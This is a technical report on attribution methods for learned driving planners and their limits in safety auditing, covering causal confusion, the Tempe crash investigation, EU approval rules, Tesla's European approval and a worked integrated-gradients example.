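# Attribution methods for learned driving planners and their limits in safety auditing

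## Learned planners and the idea of attribution

A planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that determines how the vehicle should move, such as whether to brake for the car ahead, which lane to take and how tightly to turn. Engineers used to write planners by hand, as rules and cost calculations. Many vehicles now use a neural network instead. Such a learned planner has no written rules to look up when the ego vehicle (the one it controls) brakes for no visible reason.

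Attribution methods are one response to this. An attribution assigns each part of the network's input, such as a pixel, a nearby car or the vehicle's own speed, a number representing its contribution to one particular output. This report examines whether such numbers can explain why a planner chose a manoeuvre well enough for a safety auditor to judge the planner.

### Types of learned planner

Early automated vehicles were mostly modular. One program found the lanes and the other road users, another forecast how those users would move, a planner chose a course, and a controller turned it into steering and braking. Stanley, which in 2005 became the first vehicle to complete a desert race set by the US defence research agency DARPA, worked this way (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*). When a modular vehicle makes a mistake,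 an engineer can find where it arose by checking what each program passed to the next. However, errors in one program carry through to later ones, and people chose the formats for passing information between programs without proof that they suit driving.

A neural network can handle only the planning step, working from a list of what is on the road. PlanT 2.0, an open-source research model that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) describe in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, is one such object-level planner. It takes a top-down map of the road, the speed limit, the intended route, and an entry for each nearby object giving its position, heading and class (vehicle, pedestrian and so on). It receives no camera images. It outputs eight waypoints, a quarter of a second apart, and a path of 20 points, a metre apart. Two of the waypoints determine the planned speed, and the path determines the steering.

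An end-to-end planner works from sensor data. PilotNet (2016) only converted images from a front camera into a steering angle. Later designs have much more internal structure. UniAD (2023) uses several cameras and has internal stages for detecting, tracking and forecasting other road users, but a single planning objective shapes the training of every stage. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) defines a system as end-to-end by that shared objective, however much internal structure it has.

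Companies sit at different points on this range. Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla dropped a modular design for an end-to-end one, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo trains its model jointly but keeps explicit objects and road elements inside it, as the company explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and a separate layer checks each planned path before the vehicle follows it. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) Waymo warns that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". (Waymo competes with the companies that build them, so this is hardly neutral testimony, though few researchers would dispute that such systems are hard to inspect.)

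What an attribution explains depends on the form of the planner's output. If the output is a steering angle, the attribution explains a single number. A planner that picks among manoeuvres, such as "keep lane" or "change left", usually computes a score for each, and the attribution can show what raised the winning score. A path of waypoints consists of dozens of numbers, so someone has to decide which of them, or which summary of them, to explain. Waypoints do have an advantage in safety work because engineers can check them against the road edge and the positions of other vehicles before the car moves.

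### Training, and what can go wrong with it

Most learned planners are trained by imitation learning. Engineers record an expert, either a human driver or a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of a simulator, and adjust the network until its output matches what the expert did in the same situation. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, instead of copying an expert, the network drives, usually in simulation, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward for safety, progress or comfort. The two methods are easy to combine. Waymo, for instance, uses human driving data and also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

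A model that learns to drive by imitation can come to rely on an effect of the driver's actions instead of their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two copies of one network trained on the same recordings. Model A receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which includes a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked out. Both models fit the recordings closely, but on the road B drives well and A does not. A has learned to brake only when the light is on, and because the light is an effect of braking, A never starts to brake.

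This reliance on something that accompanied the expert's action without causing it is called causal confusion. Engineers usually test a network on recordings they held back from training, but this check misses the problem because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too, so model A passes.

Besides the brake-light thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues report real experiments in which they gave networks an extra input showing the expert's previous action. In the video game Pong, this input was a small symbol on the screen. The network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-back recordings better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. The paper also reproduces driving results by Wang and colleagues from a simulated city. A planner with access to its own past positions fitted held-back data better than one without that history (a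 perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The spread around both collision averages is wide, so the ratio between them is imprecise.

Researchers still disagree about what causes such failures. Some put them down to a shift in the data, because once the network drives, its own mistakes lead it into situations that the expert never recorded. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions this dispute and treats the failures, under either name, as a persistent hazard with no easy general fix. A well-known example is the "inertia problem", in which a planner that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

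Attribution is meant to let an auditor look inside model A, see that its decision depended 90 per cent on the brake light and 2 per cent on the pedestrian, and catch the fault before the car reaches a road.

### Three families of attribution method

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They treat the network as a function F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number, and compare x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline. An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), measured against the baseline. They use a baseline because calling something a cause implies a comparison with what would have happened without it.

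A toy planner shows how the families of attribution methods differ. It brakes fully (output 1) if there is a stopped car or a red light ahead, and otherwise does not brake (output 0). In this example, both are present, so it brakes.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Here the braking is already at its maximum, so a slightly nearer car or a slightly brighter light doesn't change it, and both inputs get an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients, the best-known method of this family, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input.

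Masking or removal methods delete part of the input and run the network again. If they delete only the car, the planner still brakes for the light, and vice versa. A method that removes one thing at a time therefore gives both zero again, this time because either one is enough to make the planner brake.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is an input's average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. For example, if a planner outputs 0 for an empty road and 1 when a car, a light or both are present, whichever is added first accounts for the whole change from 0 to 1. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Calculating the value exactly is impractical for images, because n inputs have n! possible orders and even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. SHAP, a popular family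 of methods, therefore estimates it.

So different methods can give attributions of 0 and 0 or ½ and ½ for the same decision, and both results are arithmetically correct. A reader has to know which method produced an attribution.

The families also overlap more than their names suggest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count SHAP among 26 methods that work by simulated removal, because computing a Shapley value also requires a rule for what the network receives in place of a missing input, such as a zero, a blur, or values from other examples. Each of these choices can produce images unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may then change simply because the image is strange. This is less of a problem for object-level planners, because deleting a car from the list leaves an ordinary road with one fewer car.

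### Attention weights are something else

Many current planners are transformers, networks that process their input as a set of items and compute, at every layer, how strongly to mix information from each item into the others. These mixing strengths, called attention weights, are available from every run without extra computation and are easy to draw on top of a scene. A weight describes how much information flows from one place to another inside the network, but not how later layers use that information or whether they ignore it. Researchers have nevertheless often read the weights as a ranking of what mattered.

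Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether PlanT 2.0's attention weights pick out the objects that affect its plans, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object in turn, ran the planner again, and called the object relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. The thresholds are that high because shuffling the order of the object list can alone shift the plan by nearly as much, which is itself a worrying flaw in the planner.

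On straight roads with one lane in each direction and one relevant object, the method that sums all the weights found that object 98.3 per cent of the time. With two relevant objects on a multi-lane road, it found 48.6 per cent of them. False alarms were common even on the simplest roads. At the strictest setting, when the method flagged a single object on those roads, that object was relevant in only 27.9 per cent of cases. In one junction scene, the attention focused on a car straight ahead that was leaving the junction and missed the car crossing the ego vehicle's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that the training is responsible, since the expert that PlanT imitates sets its speed by the vehicle in front.

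Some of those false alarms may be less serious than they look. An object that changed the planned speed by 1.9 metres per second counts as irrelevant here. Removing one object at a time can also make two objects that each justify braking both seem irrelevant, as with the toy planner. The missed crossing car is harder to explain this way. Earlier work on the first PlanT reported better results for attention, but it tested the weights indirectly, by letting a rule-based driver react only to the object with the highest weight and measuring how well the driver avoided collisions.

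### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate. They write about language models, but the distinction applies directly to driving. Suppose a heat map for model A, the one that brakes for the dashboard light, highlights the pedestrian on the crossing. People would find the map plausible because a good driver would brake for a pedestrian, but it is unfaithful because the model's braking depends on the light.

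An attribution map that looks plausible but does not match the model's workings is worse for safety than no explanation, because it removes the suspicion that would have led someone to test further. People cannot tell whether a map is accurate by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures only how plausible an explanation is.

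Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. In a common one, the tester erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes, then erases the lowest-ranked parts and checks that it does not. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. An auditor can use this standard if someone has measured the method's faithfulness for the planner and kind of scene being audited.

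### How researchers test planners

The easiest way to test a planner is to replay recorded drives. A standard source is nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving with camera, lidar and radar data, maps and labelled objects. In open-loop testing, the planner receives the recorded sensor data and produces a path, which is scored on how close it comes to the one the human drove. The vehicle never follows the planned path. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to anything one does.

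The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points on the two paths. A plan that is off by 0, 0.5 and 1 metre at three points has an ADE of 0.5 metres. It would have the same ADE whether it drifted towards a cyclist or away from one. ADE can also be used to compare a planner's plans before and after a change to the scene, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did.

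In closed-loop testing, the planner drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Other vehicles can react, and small errors can grow into large ones. Open-loop and closed-loop tests often rank planners differently. Guan and colleagues give several reasons, among them that open-loop scores penalise a safe path for differing from the human's and never show whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. *DriveE2E* (2025) argues that open-loop scores keep some value when the recorded scenes are varied and difficult, which most of nuScenes is not, but it still calls closed-loop testing essential.

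A different measure, AUROC, applies to warning signals, which are meant to tell bad plans from good ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad plan gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. If two bad plans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good plans score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad plan scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

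ADE and collision counts don't measure what a planner's decisions depend on. Li and colleagues found that removing all camera input hardly changes open-loop scores on nuScenes. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to audit planners by other means. The vehicle's own speed and heading are enough to predict most of the recorded path, so a planner can score well on this test while making almost no use of visual information about the road ahead.

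## What approval authorities and crash investigators ask

Path errors and collision counts help engineers choose between planners. An approval authority must decide whether a vehicle may use public roads, and a crash investigator must determine why a particular vehicle hit somebody. Either might want an explanation of a network's decision, but the investigators of a fatal crash in 2018 got their explanation from ordinary software logs. The closest the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles come to requiring an explanation is one short line about data recording.

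### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that examines transport accidents without assigning legal liability, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors.

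Uber's software was modular. One stage used data from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras to detect objects and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The software then assigned the object a goal typical of its class, such as driving along its lane, and predicted its path from this goal and its earlier positions. If that path crossed the path of Uber's vehicle, the software changed the vehicle's plan.

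Two design details mattered a great deal. The software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed. It also assumed that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was, because such an object had no goal.

The NTSB's timeline, slightly condensed, runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
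|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
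| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane; emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as one. Each time the software changed her classification, it lost the history of her movement, which would have shown her walking steadily across the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, adds that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

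The last 1.2 seconds involved a different part of the design, the emergency handling. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software alerted the operator and planned only a gentle slowdown, even though braking hard could have softened the impact.

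A rough calculation from the timeline suggests that a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left the vehicle enough distance to stop. It was then about 74 metres from the point of impact and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits.

Investigators want to know why a vehicle moved as it did, as well as how it moved. In one crash, the NTSB found from the data that 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. The vehicle had begun to slow for that turn by 1.5 seconds before impact. Anyone looking only at its speed would think it was reacting to the pedestrian.

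Investigators depended on Uber for this evidence. They built the timeline from the company's summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings, which it supplied at their request. They also asked what Uber's later software changes would have done. Uber ran the crash data through a version from September 2018 and reported that it classified the pedestrian correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This evidence is useful, but Uber was testing its own product. The new version also contained many changes, including keeping an object's history when its class changed and dropping the one-second suppression, so the replay doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

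Even this detailed record does not show which features of the lidar data led the classifier to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The investigators could still identify a dangerous design because the faulty steps after classification were explicit rules.

### What an end-to-end planner might leave unrecorded

Suppose an end-to-end planner had been driving. Its developer could still have stored the sensor data, the speed and the planned path at each moment. Most of the other entries in the table would have no counterpart. A network that turns camera images directly into waypoints need not assign the pedestrian a class, give her a goal or predict her path. It has no explicit moment at which an object's history disappears. (If a separate, hand-written layer suppressed the braking, that layer could still log what it did.)

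An investigator would see a vehicle that held its course for four seconds with a pedestrian in view. The network might have failed to detect her, detected her but expected her to stay where she was, or expected her to cross but given this too little weight in the plan. These faults need different repairs, and the investigator couldn't tell them apart from the planned path alone. The investigator would also find it hard to tell whether the vehicle slowed slightly before impact for the pedestrian or for the turn.

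Some end-to-end planners produce intermediate outputs that an engineer could log, such as those of UniAD's internal stages or the explicit objects in Waymo's model. These logs would restore some of the missing rows. But in a network trained as a whole, the planning stage can use internal signals that the readable outputs don't capture. A log entry reading "pedestrian, crossing" would therefore show that part of the network had the information, but not that the plan depended on it.

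The investigator could still do what Uber did and run the software again on the recorded data. With the exact version of the network and its complete input, someone could compute attributions for the moment when the vehicle should have braked, or edit the scene and see how the plan changes. Both require the developer to have stored the input and to hand over the network, or at least run the experiments for the investigator.

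### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

In the EU, vehicles need type approval before they go on the road. A national authority assesses the design and issues a certificate that covers vehicles built to that design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves in designated car parks. An amendment in 2026 added separate technical specifications for the parking systems.

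The Commission considered these systems too complex to assess by performance tests alone, so the manufacturer must also submit documents that argue for the system's safety. These documents include a description of the system's functions and sensors, a block diagram of the software, the conditions in which the vehicle can operate, and an account of how the manufacturer chose its test scenarios, with the results and their uncertainty. The argument must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which means no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for market introduction.

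The information form also has an entry for the "means by which the realization of ADS (automated driving system) logic is determined". The maker of a hand-written planner might describe its rules. For a learned planner, the maker could presumably describe how the network was trained, but that would not explain any single decision.

The tests concern behaviour. On urban and rural roads, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, for vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h. (The vehicle in Tempe was doing about 71 km/h when its radar first detected the pedestrian.) If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is at least

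v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2.

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the hardest braking assumed, ρ is the delay before braking starts, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For vehicles whose passengers are all seated and belted, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. An examiner can check all this without knowing anything about the planner.

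Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, interprets the whole regulation as a response to opacity. The article starts from the researcher Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge among those affected, and the way machine learning works. Eriksson adds a fourth, the behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open physical environment. On this analysis, regulators limit where the vehicle may drive, test what the whole system does instead of how its components work, and rely on road testing and monitoring after approval. In Eriksson's account, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment that continues on the road.

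The text of the regulation largely supports this reading, though examiners must also spot-check that the manufacturer has built the design and followed the processes described in its documents. There is a good case for testing behaviour, since how the planner works makes no difference to a pedestrian as long as the vehicle stops. But examiners can run only a limited number of scenarios, and a planner with causal confusion could pass them all if the misleading cue it relies on were present each time.

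The recording rules come closest to requiring an explanation. While active, the system must log 17 kinds of event, including the start of emergency operation, a detected collision, a system failure and an aborted lane change. With each event it must store the date, time, position, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The European Commission doesn't define what counts as a reason. A short code such as "obstacle ahead" would probably satisfy the requirement, and a hand-written monitor could generate it without access to what influenced the network.

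A log that met only these requirements would have been of limited use in Tempe. It would not have had to include the objects the system detected, their predicted paths or the plans it considered. Its first entry after the system's activation 19 minutes earlier would probably have been the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, but the NTSB's timeline has decisive changes only 0.3 seconds apart. The recommended storage capacity is 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. Manufacturers may record far more, and those that develop learned planners generally have reasons to, but these requirements don't guarantee that investigators will have the extra data.

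One provision does restrict what a decision may depend on, by forbidding the system to weigh people according to their personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. An examiner could check a hand-written planner for this by reading its code. In a learned planner, the training data could have introduced an unintended difference in treatment that no line of code would show. The examiner can detect this only by examining how the planner's decisions vary with the people in the scene.

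### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

The learned planner that has caused the most argument in Europe is Tesla Assisted Driving, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until this autumn. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver has to watch the road, so the law treats it as driver assistance and the regulation on fully automated vehicles doesn't apply. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says that a car with this system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

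Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* explains that Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance, because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they keep their eyes on the road. Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 allows a national authority to approve new technology that existing rules don't accommodate, provided it is at least as safe. RDW approved the system under this exemption on 10 April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands. Other member states may recognise the approval individually, and twelve had done so by early December, most recently Italy. EU-wide approval requires a vote in a committee of member states.

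RDW bases its approval on more than a year and a half of examination and testing, on its own track and on public roads. It concluded that the system, used correctly, improves road safety, but it has not published the evidence. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW refuses to explain how it evaluated the system because this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla has pressed for such secrecy since late 2024. According to Reuters, Tesla also gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures and had done its own tests, but it did not specify how it measured safety.

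A regulator could have a perfectly faithful explanation of every decision the network made and still not release it. In Burrell's terms, this is opacity through secrecy, and no attribution method can fix it.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation based in Brussels, has led the criticism. Six days after the approval, it sent nine questions to RDW, the approval authority (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for the evidence of a safety benefit, data on how well the system monitors the driver, and details of any testing at night or in other countries. It also asked how RDW had dealt with two US investigations, one into cars running red lights and another into the system's failure to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable.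 In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC maintains that no public evidence supports the authority's claim.

None of the nine questions is about why the network makes the decisions it does. Even the sharpest critics want evidence of performance and supervision, which is roughly what the type-approval system is designed to produce. In the red-light cases, a regulator could judge how serious the problem is from a count of violations. The count would not show whether the planner missed the light, assigned it to the wrong lane or followed the car in front through the junction, and the repair depends on which of these happened.

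Authorities can more easily leave such questions unasked when a driver is present. Just Auto quotes an Estonian official who worried about speeding but said the country accepted the system because drivers retain responsibility. Denmark's road authority likewise holds drivers fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit. The argument is legally sound, but its strength as a safety argument depends on how well people supervise a system that is usually right. In its investigation of the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the operator's long distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency.

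Tesla has made several changes in response to regulators. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a lower cap on how far the system may exceed the speed limit. Jakobi adds that the margin resets to zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers are warned earlier. These measures restrict the system or make it monitor the driver more closely, and an authority can verify them without looking inside the network.

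As of early December 2026, the EU had not yet voted. Two earlier meetings ended without a vote, and the Commission moved the next from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister favours a quick approval. But the Commission has written that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to settle safety concerns, and a country that has recognised the approval nationally is not bound to vote yes. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

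How crashes should be investigated is also disputed. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat crashes involving these systems more like aviation incidents and to publish their findings, because a software fault affects every car running the same version. When a Swiss representative asked in July whether RDW would analyse safety data from other countries that adopt its approval, the authority said it would contact the country concerned and discuss the situation.

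### Other rules and standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but this duty does not apply directly to vehicles. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules under those laws. A demand for explanations could therefore apply to driving systems, but only once a vehicle regulation included it.

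The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems, built around an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case, tests, and monitoring in service. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, which gives Britain a legal basis for inquiries like the one in Tempe.

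The United States has no approval step like Europe's. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks them afterwards. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised federal guidance for offering no means of evaluating an automated driving system. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. These reports describe the circumstances of a crash but do not explain why the planner acted as it did.

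Industry standards leave more room for explanations. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, both call for a structured safety argument supported by evidence, which could include attributions. Neither prescribes an attribution method, so a developer would have to show that the chosen method can be trusted.

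### Three questions for an audit

No authority in these cases asked for an attribution. An auditor of a learned planner can still draw three questions from the cases, each needing a different kind of evidence.

*What did the system register and decide?* The NTSB could answer this for the Uber crash in Tempe almost to the tenth of a second. For a learned planner, the answer has to come from stored inputs, planned paths and any readable intermediate outputs the design provides. Attribution is a poor substitute for these records. In Tempe, Uber's software tracked the pedestrian for about four seconds without changing its plan in response to her. A faithful attribution for the planned path during that time would have given her a share close to zero, just as it would have if the sensors had missed her altogether.

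Approval authorities and crash investigators ask whether the vehicle would have acted differently if some element of the scene had been absent. Uber's replay tested changed software on the same scene. An auditor can instead keep the software fixed and remove the bicycle, the parked car or the traffic light to see whether the plan changes and by how much. This would have settled whether the vehicle in Tempe was slowing for the pedestrian or for the turn, even without a log of its plans. Attribution methods are meant to be quicker because they score every element at once instead of requiring a new run for each. The scores are useful only if they agree with what those runs would have shown.

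*Does it rely on things that should not matter?* The concern may be legal, as with the EU's ban on weighing people by their personal characteristics, or technical, as with the dashboard light that misleads an imitation-trained planner. One crash or scene can't settle the question, because the auditor is looking for a pattern across many decisions. Removing or altering elements of the input works well for testing a suspicion somebody already has, such as that the planner treats adults and children differently, but it helps much less with finding a cue nobody has thought of. An attribution method that scores every part of the input might help here by directing the auditor to a patch of road or a dashboard reading that nobody had suspected.

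## Integrated gradients, worked through on a braking rule

If a planner is simple enough, anyone with a pencil can compare its attributions with the results of changing the scene.

Take a planner that controls only the brake. It has two inputs: the closing speed v, which is how fast the vehicle is catching up with the car ahead, in metres per second, and the gap g between them, in metres. Its braking in m/s² is

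f(v, g) = min(6, max(0, v − 0.2g)).

The demand for braking is v − 0.2g, where v is the closing speed in m/s and g is the gap in metres. The planner doesn't brake when the demand is negative, and it never brakes harder than 6 m/s². If v = 10 and g = 10, the vehicle is one second from a collision, the demand is 8, and the planner brakes at the full 6 m/s². Which input is responsible, the speed or the gap?

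### Why plain gradients fail here

The gradients for speed and gap are both zero here, as they were for the toy planner that faced both a stopped car and a red light. If the vehicle were closing at 9.9 m/s instead of 10, the demand would be 7.9, still well above the limit, and the braking would stay at 6. An auditor who relied on gradients would conclude that neither the speed nor the gap contributed to an emergency stop.

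Researchers call this saturation. It is a particular nuisance in safety work, because a planner's output tends to reach its limits in emergencies.

Image networks saturate too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post by the inventors of integrated gradients (IG) on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes a network that recognises a fireboat in a photograph with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the results accounts for only 0.000046 of that score. When the inventors dimmed the photograph step by step towards black, the score barely changed until about a fifth of the brightness remained, then fell sharply. Almost all the informative gradients therefore came from very dark copies of the photograph.

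### The formula

For input number i, with baseline x′ and actual input x, Sundararajan and colleagues define

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's inputs move at a steady rate along a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along this line. Multiplying that average by the total change in an input gives that input's contribution to the output.

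For the braking rule, let the baseline be a closing speed of 0 and a gap of 100 m, as a stand-in for an empty road. Along the line, v = 10α and g = 100 − 90α, so the demand is 28α − 20. It reaches 0 at α = 0.714 and 6 at α = 0.929. Before that stretch the planner isn't braking, and after it the brakes are at their limit, so all the gradients come from the 21.4 per cent of the line in between. There the gradient is 1 for speed and −0.2 for the gap. The attributions are therefore

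speed: 10 × 1 × 0.214 = +2.14

gap: (−90) × (−0.2) × 0.214 = +3.86.

They add up to 6, which is all the braking there is to explain.

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent. For the braking rule, 20 steps give a slightly larger error of nearly 7 per cent. Four points fall in the stretch that matters, and the attributions add up to 5.6 instead of 6. With 300 steps they add up to 5.97. With only three steps, no point falls in that stretch, so both attributions are zero. An analyst can always catch this kind of error by comparing the total with the change in output it should equal.

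### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by listing properties that any attribution method ought to have, which they called axioms, and proving that IG has them, rather than by showing that its pictures look sensible.

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this rule whenever the output is saturated. Second, a feature must get zero attribution if the function doesn't depend on it. For example, outside temperature must get zero attribution if the brake controller ignores it.

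Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. Most networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The braking rule can be written as ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 6), where d is the demand, or as 6 − ReLU(6 − ReLU(d)). Networks built from these two formulas always brake identically, and IG gives them the same attributions because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass shares of the output backwards from layer to layer, can give different attributions for networks that behave identically.

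Linearity requires that if a planner's braking is 70 per cent of one network's output plus 30 per cent of another's, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions.

Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It gives the numbers a unit: a gap with an attribution of +3.86 contributed 3.86 m/s² of braking, compared with the baseline. (Linearity and completeness look harmless, but a later impossibility theorem shows that they come at a price.)

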